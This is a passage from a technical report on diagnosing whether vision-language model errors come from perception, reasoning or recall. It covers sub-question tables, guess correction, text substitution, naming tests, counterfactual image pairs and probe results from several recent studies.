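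Guessing can even reverse the diagnosis. In the invented example, the system got 24 main questions wrong and gave the right sub-answer for 15 of them, so perception seems intact in 62.5% of the errors. Suppose, though, that the sub-questions are yes/no questions and that a system without the fact guesses right half the time. The guess correction then gives

(0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

On this estimate, the system had the fact in only six of the 24 cases. It guessed in the other 18 and was right in nine of them, so most of the errors now look like perception errors. Among the correct main answers, the 14 wrong sub-answers imply another 14 lucky guesses, so the system gave 28 of the 76 correct main answers (37%) without having the fact.

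Even the 25% is very uncertain with so few errors. Flipping a coin 24 times gives at least 15 heads about 15% of the time, so the system may not have had the fact in any of these cases. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 58%.

The results for Pythia, the model that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, resemble the invented ones. Both answers were right in 47.4% of cases, only the main answer in 18.6%, only the sub-answer in 20.7%, and neither in 13.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues stress that 28.1% of the correct main answers came with a wrong sub-answer. Of the wrong main answers, 61% came with a correct sub-answer. But about 88% of the human-written sub-questions in the part of the data that Uehara and colleagues used for validation were yes/no questions, and correcting for a 50% guess rate would reduce the 61% to about 22%. This estimate is rough, since Pythia surely did not guess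 at random, but it shows that lucky guesses on the sub-questions could account for much of the apparent "reasoning failure".

### Does the sub-question match a step the system takes?

Using the table to diagnose errors assumes that the sub-question measures something the system needed for its main answer, and that asking it doesn't change what it measures. These assumptions can fail in three ways.

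A sub-question such as "How many purple blocks are there?" seems to suggest that there are some. On BedBench, open models that listed all the colour counts at once reported blocks of an absent colour in 22% of cases. When they got a separate question for each colour, the rate rose to 50%. For the colours that were present, average accuracy barely changed (32.5% against 33.2%), but one small model gained 26 points and another lost 33. Sub-questions can therefore make a system look more or less perceptive, depending on the model.

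Asking a sub-question before the main question can also change the main answer. Dai and colleagues tested models on ambiguous questions such as "What color is the car?" and, in one version of the prompt, told them to list the visible candidates before answering. The share of suitable responses rose from 0% to 45.1% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 3% to 89% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and from 0% to 15% for Mistral-Small-3.2. The improvement suggests that the models could have used the evidence all along, but the sub-question has then changed the answer it was meant to explain.

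Asking first can also do harm. In *NICE FACT* (2026), a study of physics questions about motion, most VLMs were poor at identifying the visual conditions that a calculation depends on, and adding their own mistaken replies to the prompt lowered the main score. Of 500 questions, the self-questioning model described above correctly answered 14% that the original model had got wrong, but failed on 8% that the original had got right. These new errors were concentrated on simple questions, such as those about colour, that did not need breaking up. Asking each question in a fresh session prevents earlier replies from affecting later ones.

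A sub-question can also be easier than the main question. "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" offers two choices, whereas judging ripeness may require telling one shade of yellow from another, so a system can answer the sub-question correctly and still lack the detail it needed. Main questions also often need several facts at once. If a system gets each of five facts right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. On BedBench, the open models counted a randomly chosen colour correctly about 32% of the time, but four colours at once only about 4% of the time. A system that answers one sub-question correctly may well have misperceived something else, so it makes sense to ask about every fact that a person would need.

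Asking for a box around each leg is a harder test than asking for the number of legs because, as Ding and colleagues note, a number can come from the language prior, while a box has to mark a place in the image. They scored only the number of boxes, so a system could pass with boxes in the wrong places, but a person can check the positions at a glance.

The most serious problem is that the system may not take the step. A person might find the total number of blocks by adding up the counts for each colour. On BedBench, the open models' direct answers for the total matched the sum of their own colour counts on 4.0% of objects, less than the 5.4% expected by chance. The direct answers were also right far more often than the sums (31.8% against 3.8%). These models evidently estimate the total in some other way. If one of them gets both the total and the number of red blocks wrong, it would be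 a mistake to conclude from the table that miscounting the red blocks caused the wrong total.

Training a model to answer the sub-questions better doesn't make it use the answers. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* reports that training on 800 examples raised the share of objects for which Qwen3.5-27B got every colour count right from 3.0% to 68.6%. When shown the same objects, the trained model named the most common colours correctly only 35.0% of the time, and only 40.8% of the time when all of its own counts were right. When given those correct counts as text instead of the picture, it named the most common colours correctly 99.4% of the time. Its correct counts are unlikely to be lucky guesses, because a full set is so hard to guess. The model could count the colours and compare the counts, but it made little use of either ability when answering the question from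 the picture, so "reasoning error" would be the wrong label.

Sub-questions may still be relevant to how VLMs answer. Khoshnoodi and Bargal trained models on simple questions only and tested them on complex ones. Qwen3.5-9B scored 24.9 points higher on complex questions about CLEVR scenes after training on perception and grounding than after training on grounding alone. Both versions had learned the same answer format, so format can't explain the difference, and the researchers saw similar trends when they kept the amount of training data equal. Better perception helped with complex questions here, but the scores measure a skill across many questions, so we can't tell from them which facts the model used for any one question.

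With enough items, one can check whether errors on the main question go together with errors on the sub-questions. Going by the figures for Pythia, the system got the main question wrong in 30% of cases when its sub-answer was right and in 42% when its sub-answer was wrong. That gap is modest for facts that are supposed to decide the answer, though guessing on yes/no questions would narrow it. Part of the gap may also come from blurred or crowded pictures, which make every question harder. To control for this, one can add a sub-question about an irrelevant detail of the same picture. If errors on the banana's colour predict errors on its ripeness no better than errors on the tablecloth's colour do, there is no good reason to blame the wrong ripeness answers on misjudging the banana's colour.

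## Replacing the image or the object with words

A correct sub-answer shows that a system can produce a fact, but not that it uses the fact to answer the main question. A more direct test is to give the system the fact and see whether the error disappears. The tester writes down what a stage of the process should have produced, supplies this text alongside the picture or in place of it, and asks the main question again in a fresh session. If a system misjudges whether a banana is ripe but gets it right after reading "The banana is yellow with a few brown spots", the sentence supplied something the system had lacked.

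Replacing the image or object with words is most conclusive when the error persists. If the text is correct and complete and the answer is still wrong, a later stage is at fault, though the replaced stage may be faulty too. If the answer becomes right, the later stages evidently work when they start from text. A perception error is then likely, but the system may also have detected the colour and been unable to use it until it was given in words.

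Replacing the whole picture with a description tests whether the system can reason from correct information. If the text only names an object in the picture, it tests whether the system can recall a fact about that object without having to recognise it.

### What a description should contain

A description has to include every detail that matters without answering the question. For the question about the pig, "The animal has five legs" would give away the answer, while "two front legs and three hind legs" would still require the system to add. When a question asks only about what is visible, a description of the picture leaves little to work out, so the test is most informative for questions that take several steps.

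When a program draws the picture, an exact description is available without extra work. In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) derive geometry problems from a symbolic specification and provide each problem with diagrams and text-only versions. For other pictures, somebody has to write the description and check it.

In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) replaced the images with words in 209 picture puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. In one sequence, the pictures show a frog egg, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs, and the options are a frog egg, an adult frog, a fish and a lizard. GPT-5.2 drafted a description of all the panels and options in each puzzle. An annotator then checked that the description left nothing out, did not state the rule and did not favour any option.

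The 209 puzzles come from a larger collection of 1,391. The researchers excluded all puzzles about rotation and three-dimensional shapes, because a text description would either lose too much or give away the transformation. The excluded puzzles include some of the hardest for VLMs. On the abstract 3D puzzles, the three strongest models averaged 34.6%, while people scored 85.0%. The method therefore can't be used to study some of the errors that most need explaining.

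### Describing first, then solving

Before supplying any descriptions, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had five models write their own. In a single reply, each model described the puzzle as if to someone who could not see it, reasoned about it and chose one of four options. GPT-5.2 then checked each description against the verified one and the picture to judge whether the model had correctly identified the objects, the layout and the options.

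Human annotators labelled all 1,045 descriptions by the same criterion and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 92.8% of them. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. Because GPT-5.2 had also drafted the verified descriptions, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 label all the descriptions again, and the two models agreed on 97.4%.

Let A be a correct answer and D a correct description. Overall accuracy is then

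P(A) = P(D) · P(A | D) + P(not D) · P(A | not D).

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this gives 0.622 × 0.692 + 0.378 × 0.228 ≈ 0.517. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report accuracy after a correct description, and the last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct descriptions | Correct answers after a correct description | Correct answers after a faulty description |
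|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.8% | 12.0% | 13 of 25 (52.0%) | 43 of 184 (23.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7% | 62.2% | 90 of 130 (69.2%) | 18 of 79 (22.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.3% | 175 of 193 (90.7%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 85.6% | 163 of 179 (91.1%) | 27 of 30 (90.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0% | 84.7% | 156 of 177 (88.1%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

The two small models' results are consistent with the description reflecting what they had taken in. Their accuracy falls to about 25%, the same as guessing among four options, when the description is faulty. They do much better when it is correct but still fail often, so they also have trouble with the reasoning.

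Claude Opus 5 missed about 9% of the puzzles it had described correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 12%. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues infer that describing a puzzle accurately is not enough to answer it reliably. Some of these misses may still be perception errors, because the judge accepted descriptions with small omissions and was told to ignore whether the description sufficed to solve the puzzle.

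For these two models, a faulty description barely lowered accuracy. Of Claude Opus 5's 19 wrong answers, 16 (84%) followed a correct description, close to the 86% rate for all its answers. A correct description therefore gives no reason to attribute a wrong answer to faulty reasoning rather than faulty perception.

Labelling errors may partly explain this. GPT-5.2 and the human annotators disagreed about roughly 13 of Claude Opus 5's descriptions and 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If most of these were correct descriptions that GPT-5.2 had rejected, nearly half of the descriptions labelled faulty were fine. A model can also use a detail that it doesn't mention. And since both models reason before they write their visible reply, they may solve the puzzle before describing it, without using the description to reach the answer. GPT-4o described more puzzles correctly than either model but solved fewer,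 so description quality is a poor measure of what a strong model perceives.

### Supplying a better description

In the next experiment, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave three of the models the verified description along with the picture and the question. Accuracy rose for every model on every type of puzzle.

| Model | Matrix puzzles | Odd one out | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | +15.3 points | +9.8 | +41.7 |
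| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +10.2 | +4.0 | +28.4 |
| GPT-4o | +2.0 | +5.9 | +3.3 |

With the verified text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose most on the sequences, only 30% of which it had described correctly itself. It rose less on the matrices, where 70% of its descriptions had been correct, and least on the odd-one-out puzzles, where 84% had been. This is good evidence that its errors on sequences came largely from perception. Its accuracy on the odd-one-out puzzles stayed below 57% even with the verified text, so most of its errors there arose after perception.

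LLaVA had two faults at once. It described only 6 of the 98 matrix puzzles correctly, so perception was a problem, but giving it verified descriptions raised its accuracy only from 21% to 37%. Anyone who had looked only at its descriptions would have blamed perception for nearly all of its errors.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the information, though, because the prompt with the verified description also labeled the text as reliable and omitted the instruction for the model to write its own description. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not included in the comparison, so it is unknown whether better descriptions would help the strongest models.

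### Replacing perception and reasoning in turn

Researchers can replace a system's perception by giving it a description from an outside source, or replace its reasoning by passing its own description to a better reasoner. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did both in *Perception or Reasoning?*, testing four open models on 200 questions from each of 17 benchmarks.

To replace the tested model's own perception, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Luna described the picture in detail without seeing the question. The tested model then answered the question using this description, once with the picture and once without it. In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B had to read the size of an economy from a graph where two curves cross. It answered 500, but with GPT-5.6 Luna's description of the graph it chose the correct answer, 400.

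To replace reasoning, the model under test described the picture, again without seeing the question, and the stronger model answered from that text. A success counted only if the stronger model could also answer from the picture itself. Let F be the set of errors, P those that better descriptions correct, and R those that better reasoning corrects. Yang and colleagues define

perceptual headroom = |P| / |F| and reasoning headroom = |R| / |F|.

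Averaged over the benchmarks, perceptual headroom was 43% to 48% for the four models, and reasoning headroom was 33% to 43%. Their relative size depended on both the model and the task. On MME, a general benchmark, better descriptions corrected 79% of Gemma-3-27B's errors, and better reasoning corrected 51%. For Qwen3-VL-2B, better descriptions corrected 55% and better reasoning corrected 70%.

Many errors belong to both sets. The overlap can be calculated from the published ratios, since |P ∩ R| = |P| + |R| − |P ∪ R|. On average, either replacement alone would have corrected 39–44% of the errors that at least one of them corrected. "Perception error" and "reasoning error" describe these equally well, because a strong reasoner can often answer correctly from a vague description, and a precise description can remove a difficult step for a weak reasoner.

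Some errors are corrected by neither replacement. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures, better descriptions corrected more errors than better reasoning did for all four models. Yang and colleagues suggest that failures on such a benchmark may not primarily reflect weak reasoning. But for Qwen3-VL-4B, better descriptions corrected 15% of the errors and better reasoning 6%, and the two replacements together corrected only about 18%. About 82% remain unexplained, so it is too early to say what limits the model on this benchmark.

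The counting rule also favours perception. An error enters P if the model succeeds with either of two descriptions, with or without the picture, so there are four chances to enter P but at most two to enter R. Random guessing among four options would produce at least one correct answer 68% of the time in four attempts and 44% of the time in two. The models were not guessing randomly, but some answers will change just because the prompt has changed. Repeating the runs with an uninformative text of similar length would show how many errors disappear for that reason.

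*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tests whether VLMs can learn a visual concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. In one condition, the model reasons from the objects' true attributes. In another, a program that makes no logical errors reasons from the attributes the model read off the pictures. This is a cleaner way to replace the model's reasoning than using a stronger VLM, because the program cannot fill gaps in the readings with its own knowledge, although it guesses at random when the readings conflict.

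The replacement that helps more shows which weakness is larger. Gemma 4 31B reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the answer classes) of 0.849 with the true attributes and 0.793 with the program. The main analysis in *What Makes a Gavagai?* measured the effect of misperception differently from the effect of faulty reasoning. Comparing the two like for like confirmed its conclusion for 13 of 16 models, so even with clean replacements, the conclusion can depend on how one compares them.

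### Why different methods blame perception to different degrees

Training can further check a diagnosis, because practice on the skill identified as weak should help. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, replaced images with captions to find questions for training perception. A language model wrote questions from detailed captions, and the researchers kept those that two VLMs answered wrongly from the picture but correctly from the caption.

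Training on these questions and on reasoning problems raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, from 70.9% to 74.5%. Leaving out the perception questions lowered the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MMStar, another general test, by 1.6%. The labels therefore seem useful for choosing training data. They are less informative about reasoning, because every question came from the caption and the models mostly had to find the answer there.

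Wu and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 read Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning on three sets of visual mathematics problems, and Claude attributed 86.9% of the wrong answers to perception errors. By contrast, the better descriptions that Yang and colleagues supplied corrected only 15–32% of the errors that Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller model of the same family, made on MathVista, MathVerse and MATH-Vision.

The models and the problems may differ, but this gap is too large to ignore. A judge who reads the reasoning can blame a wrong answer on a misread number. Substitution tests whether correcting the number would have made the answer right, which it may not if the model also makes a mistake in the algebra. The 15–32% may also be too low, because a description written without knowledge of the question can leave out an angle needed to answer it. The share of errors due to perception is probably between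 these figures, but neither method can determine where.

### When text is simply easier than a picture

When replacing an image with text improves a system's answers, the cause is unclear if the text differs from the image in both content and form. Having the system write the text itself holds the content fixed. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) does this with mathematics problems presented as images. The model first copies the problem's text out of the image, then solves the problem from its own copy.

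All the models in the study did worse on images than on text with the same meaning. The test with the models' own copies indicates that they could recover the problem from the image, so misreading does not explain the gap. *Seeing Isn't Enough* suggests that training may give image vectors the right meaning without enabling them to trigger the reasoning that the same content triggers as text. In this report's terms, that is closer to unused perception than to a perception error.

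The remedy is to ask the question in three separate sessions, once with the picture, once with the system's own description instead of the picture, and once with a correct description. When the answer from the picture is wrong, the other two answers narrow down the cause.

| Own description | Correct description | Natural reading | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Unused perception: the system had the information but used it only in words | The description came with reasoning that already solved the problem |
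| Wrong | Right | Perception error | The system saw the detail but left it out of its description |
| Wrong | Wrong | Reasoning or knowledge error | There is a perception error as well, or the "correct" description lacks something |
| Right | Wrong | None | The answers are unstable, or one description is misleading; repeat the test |

The system should write its description without seeing the main question, as in the study by Yang and colleagues. Otherwise it may answer the question first and adjust the description to fit that answer. But without the question, the system has no basis for choosing which details to mention.

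Yang and colleagues compared models' accuracy when answering from the picture with their accuracy when answering from their own descriptions of it. The two were closely correlated across models and benchmarks (R² = 0.97), and using the description lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1 to 3.4 points. Words were therefore not generally easier than pictures in these tests, unlike in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, where the images contained written problems. However, averages can hide losses on some questions and gains on others, and a single error may well depend on a detail that the description omits. Asking for the number, colour and position of everything visible can reduce this risk, since it covers most questions without revealing the one at issue.

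The written-description test of Ding and colleagues is a substitution of this kind.

### Naming the object

Some questions need a fact that no description of the picture would contain. A photograph of a moth does not show where the species lives, so the system has to recognise the moth and then recall its range. To find out which step fails, one can put the name into the question. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues make this named question the last of four tests:

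1. The model has to confirm the right name ("Is the insect in the image a pale tussock moth?") and reject three distractors. If it fails, the label is "unknown entity".
2. The researchers degrade pictures that the model has recognised, with more and more blur, noise, compression and loss of resolution. They keep the first version in which the model no longer confirms the name, and label it "visual-evidence failure".
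3. If the model recognises the object in the original picture, it answers the main question. A correct answer counts as "success".
4. If that answer is wrong, the model gets the question again with the name in it and the picture still in view. A correct answer now makes the fact "unrecallable", and a wrong one makes it "unknown".

They applied the tests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They used 2,116 questions about plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection and 4,863 about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings from PopVQA. They had already removed yes/no and either/or questions, as well as any question that one of the models answered correctly when a white canvas replaced the picture. This last filter removes many questions that a model could answer from a language prior.

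The table gives the range across the four models, leaving out the artificially degraded pictures.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Success | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |

Most failures came after recognition, and in most of those the name did not help. The order of the tests affects these figures. A model that fails the recognition test gets the label "unknown entity" even if it would have answered the main question correctly. For example, it might have recognised a bird only as some kind of parrot, which could be enough to answer the question. Recognition is also easier here than in normal use, because the model only has to confirm a name rather than produce one.

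A correct answer to a question that names the subject does not prove that the model had stored the fact. In one PopVQA example, the picture shows the Gerasimov Institute of Cinematography and the question asks what country the place is in. Once the question includes the name, someone who has never heard of the institute could guess the answer, Russia, from the surname. The white-canvas filter cannot catch such cases because it uses the question without the name.

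Naming the object also rewords the question, and rewording alone changes some answers. Asking another question that changes the wording without giving the name would separate the two effects. Inserting the name of a different moth would also help. If the answer switches to that moth's range, the model is retrieving a fact tied to the name. If the answer stays the same, the first improvement may have been luck.

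### Why a name can succeed where the picture fails

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from inside the models that the gap between pictures and names is real. It compared 14 VLMs with the language models they were built from, and 11 did worse than the original on questions of factual recall. The facts had been available to the language models, so these VLMs had either lost them in later training or could not retrieve them from a picture.

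Venhoff and colleagues argue that recalling a fact about a pictured object takes two steps. The model must first form an internal representation of the object, such as a particular actor, and then retrieve a fact linked to it. A language model processes its input in a fixed sequence of layers. If the text names the actor, the representation forms early enough for the layers that handle factual recall to use it. Given only the picture, some models don't identify the actor until after those layers.

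This was tested on three models with a large performance loss and two with a small one, partly by activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another and watching how the output changes. Only the two models with a small loss identified the object early enough. Copying the representation of the object from the language model into the VLM restored performance, which is strong evidence that a missing or late representation caused the loss. Step-by-step reasoning also restored performance.

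The second remedy needs no access to the model's internals. Once the system has written "This is Tom Cruise", the name is part of its input and goes through all the layers from the beginning. According to Vo and colleagues, a study by Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), from which they took the named question, also found that models recognise the subject of an image too late to recall facts about it. So when a system gives the wrong birth year for an actor in a photograph, it is worth asking it to name the actor first and then answer. If it then answers correctly without being given the name, it both recognised the actor and had the fact. But three of the 14 models showed no loss, so one can't assume that late recognition causes every failure of this kind.

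### Predicting the outcome and choosing a repair

Running four tests on every question is slow, so Vo and colleagues trained probes to predict the result of each test from the model's internal states before it starts its answer. They score the probes by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect and random guessing scores roughly the percentage of positive cases.

| What the probe predicts | Best average score | Random guessing |
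|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the object | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether an unrecognised object is unknown or the picture is degraded | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether the model answers correctly after recognising the object | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether a missing fact is unknown or unrecallable | 53.5 | 49.8 |

In the test behind the 97.0 score, every degraded picture had artificial blur and noise, and the pictures of unknown objects had none, so a probe could score well by detecting the blur. Vo and colleagues warn that the result does not carry over to natural problems such as odd viewpoints or objects that hide one another.

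In the last row, the probe scored 50.8, little better than guessing, when trained on celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings and tested on plants and animals. Perhaps a small classifier can't detect the difference between an unknown fact and an unrecallable one before the answer begins. Or the labels may be too noisy to learn from, since each depends on a single reply to a single rewording. In either case, the internal states offer little support for the distinction based on the named question, and a diagnosis that depends on it needs several rewordings.

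Vo and colleagues combined the four probes to predict the final label and compared them with a single classifier that chose among all five labels at once. The combined probes scored 49.2 on average and the single classifier 41.2, and the lead ranged from 5.1 to 11.4 points depending on the model. One likely reason is that each probe could use the internal states that suited its task. States belonging to the image worked best for recognition, and states at the end of the question worked best for facts. The result is a good argument for asking about one stage at a time, but it does not show that the model itself works through these stages.

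The researchers then used the predictions to choose a repair for each question. GPT-5 carried out the repairs, and the original model gave the final answer:

- For a degraded picture, GPT-5 produced a clearer version.
- For an unknown object, it named and briefly described the object.
- For an unrecallable fact, the original model named the object and GPT-5 put that name into the question.
- For an unknown fact, GPT-5 supplied one to three facts relevant to the question.

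Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, went from 6.3% to 45.6% on plants and animals.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the diagnosis. In most cases the largest part came from questions predicted to involve an unknown fact. For these, GPT-5 was given the question and could state the answer, which would help a model with almost any fault. The probes could hardly distinguish unknown from unrecallable facts, so many questions must have received the repair meant for the other kind, yet accuracy still rose sharply. The repair for unrecallable facts is a better test of the diagnosis, because GPT-5 only rewrites the question and adds no knowledge.

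Vo and colleagues do not report testing deliberately mismatched repairs. Ding and colleagues did swap their remedies, and the drop in accuracy suggests that their diagnosis mattered. An equivalent test for the moth and the actor would apply all four repairs to every error. If supplying facts works as well for unrecognised objects as for unknown facts, its success does not show which of the two was the problem.

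## Changing the image and keeping the question

Given the edited picture of a pig with five legs, Qwen3-VL-8B drew a box around each leg but answered "four", which suggests that it detected the extra leg but didn't use that information in its answer. Asking sub-questions or supplying a description can also point to this problem, but these methods test how the system responds to other inputs, not what its original answer depended on. A more direct test is to change the picture, ask exactly the same question in a fresh session, and see whether the answer changes. Because the wording is identical both times, expectations based on the wording alone cannot explain a different answer.

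Such a test reveals more when the change is more specific. Removing the whole picture is easy but removes everything at once, whereas erasing one leg isolates the detail that decides the answer.

### Removing the picture

If a system gives the same wrong answer with no picture, the question's wording is enough to produce that answer. A different answer is harder to interpret, because the system has to guess without the picture. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models "unknown" as an answer option. When the picture was missing, six never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time.

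Removing the images from a whole set of questions shows how many the system can answer correctly without them. Ding and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B solved 35.1% of their geometry problems without the figure and 54.1% with it. The problems were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for part of the 35.1%.

A model that scores poorly without pictures may still not be looking at the right thing when it has them. On POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present, the seven models scored about chance without the picture. Lan, Walter and colleagues blacked out only the object in question in photographs that contained it, and the models still answered "yes" 67–94% of the time. The black silhouette keeps the object's shape, so this result alone is weak evidence. But when an image editor replaced the object with an unrelated one, the six models tested still answered "yes" in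 27–63% of cases. Their next-word probabilities also favoured "yes" more strongly after the swap than with no picture, so the rest of the scene evidently suggested the missing object.

### Why a grey image misleads

A common variant replaces the picture with a plain grey one of the same size. If the answer changes, the tester concludes that it depended on the image. Ding and colleagues show that this test can go badly wrong. They used the edited pictures of animals, logos and boards described earlier, and a set called BEAF, which pairs photographs with copies that are missing one object.

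Two comparisons of how much Qwen3-VL-8B relied on the image gave opposite results. The grey image changed 94.6% of the answers about edited familiar things but only 50.3% of those about BEAF photographs. A finer comparison changed only the relevant detail and counted only cases where the model's own boxes registered the change. In those cases, the answer changed 10.9% of the time for the edited things and 91.5% of the time for BEAF.

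This happens because the picture itself triggers the prior. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the familiar count for 16.6% of the edited items without an image and 75.9% with one. Replacing the pig with a grey rectangle removes the reason to answer "four", so the answer changes even though it never depended on how many legs were visible. The change shows that something in the picture mattered, but that may only have been the kind of animal. The lower figure for BEAF is probably due to its yes/no questions, since a model that answers "no" about a photograph can easily answer "no" about a grey rectangle too.

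### Counterfactual image pairs

The two pictures in a counterfactual image pair share a question but differ in the detail that decides the answer. Vo, Dang and colleagues used neutrally worded questions about their altered pictures. To make the animal pictures, they had an image generator draw a side view and then add a leg. They kept one clear picture for each of 91 species. They altered car and shoe logos in a similar way and drew the flags, boards, illusions and grids with code. Each picture came in three sizes. The table gives the average accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

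| Subject | Change | Pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 273 | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Altered stripes, circles, points or curves | 207 | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 144 | 26.3% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | In half of them, the well-known answer is wrong | 396 | 50.9% |
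| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.4% |

The models' average accuracy was 17%, and 75.7% of their replies gave the familiar answer. The 17% overstates their performance because the illusions came with yes/no questions, on which a coin flip would score 50%. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%. Direct yes/no questions about each subject, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", did not solve the problem either. The models always answered these correctly for the unaltered pictures, but only 25.1% of the time for the altered ones.

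Some of these failures may not come from a prior. Accuracy was 17.6% on shoe logos but 0.4% on car logos, which often take up much less of the picture, so the models may have missed some of the changes. People who answered under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the changes are easy to miss at a glance.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used changes that people rarely miss, such as a rabbit with four ears. It has 554 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures, covering 379 familiar subjects. The majority answer from groups of 25 people was correct for 98.9% of the questions about ordinary pictures and 97.5% of those about edited ones. The average accuracy of 16 VLMs fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones, where they gave the familiar count in 77% of their errors. Claude Sonnet 5, with its reasoning turned off, had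 the best score on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right. Models gave the familiar count for 64–67% of the pictures with parts removed and 22–36% of those with parts added, so pictures with missing parts, such as a pig with three legs, may be a harder test.

The average of 49.5% is much higher than the 17% that Vo, Dang and colleagues reported. The multiple-choice format explains little of the gap, since the same models averaged 46.8% on open questions. The newer models may be better, but many of the edits were also larger, such as giving a giraffe five heads. The rate at which VLMs fall back on priors therefore depends heavily on the edit.

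Selecting pictures can also change the rate. In *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on the set by Vo, Dang and colleagues. This figure includes yes/no questions and is not comparable with the 17%. Lan, Sun and colleagues then used an automated pipeline to produce new pictures, such as a chair with five legs, and kept only those that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong. On 100 of these, it scored 26%, and five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 14–20%. This selection lowers the scores by design, so they don't show how often the models err in ordinary use. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 26% right even though it had failed every item during selection. Reviewers could correct the answers and repair the pictures afterwards, which may explain some of the difference, but the model probably would not have repeated all of its original errors anyway.

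None of these studies tested the strongest systems of late 2026, so it remains unclear how often those systems make such errors.

### What in the picture triggers the familiar answer

In tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, replacing the subject's name with a general term, such as "animal" for "parrot", changed almost nothing. They then blurred everything except the parts to be counted. This made the subject harder to recognise and raised accuracy on the edited pictures by an average of 4.3 points. The gain is small, but the sharp parts often still reveal the subject, since a feathered leg suggests a bird. Warning the models that some pictures were altered also added 4.3 points.

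Vo, Dang and colleagues got a larger effect by removing the background, which raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. But in some of the code-drawn pictures, this step changed much more than the background, so the gain does not come from the background alone. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

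These results fit the earlier suggestion that the prior comes largely from text but the picture triggers it, so the prior can still affect the answer when the question is worded neutrally.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) provides evidence that poor leg counting doesn't explain the errors of two small Qwen2.5-VL models. Both scored 0% on the edited animals but close to 100% on the animals in an unbiased version of the counting test.

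### When the answer stays the same

If the answer stays the same after the image changes, the system may have failed to perceive the change, or it may have perceived the change but not used it to answer. One way to tell these apart is to make the same change in a setting where the system has no prior expectation about the answer.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* does this with optical illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because of the circles around them. The researchers made one of the central circles larger, so that the well-known answer "equal" became wrong, and made matching control pictures without the surrounding circles. They then compared the two losses of accuracy:

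R = (loss on the illusions) / (loss on the controls).

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 4.5% on the illusions, a loss of 87.3 points, and from 96.6% to 52.2% on the controls, a loss of 44.3 points. The loss was about twice as large on the illusions (R is about 2), which is good evidence that GPT-5 recalled the well-known answer. But it also failed on nearly half of the changed controls, which contain no famous illusion, so some of its unchanged answers probably came from poor perception. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, R was only 0.13, and *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* attributes this model's failures mainly to weak visual processing. An unchanged answer can therefore have different causes in different models.

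This kind of ratio describes a model's behaviour over many pictures. Sorting individual answers requires evidence of what the system extracted from each picture.

### Measuring use with the system's own boxes

Ding and colleagues get this evidence by asking the system to draw a separate box around every instance of the thing in question. They do so for both pictures of a pair and compare the boxes with the answers. Let A(v) be the boxes that the system draws on picture v, and C(v) its answer to the main question. For a pair v and v′, they define

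use = P(C(v) ≠ C(v′) | A(v) differs from A(v′)).

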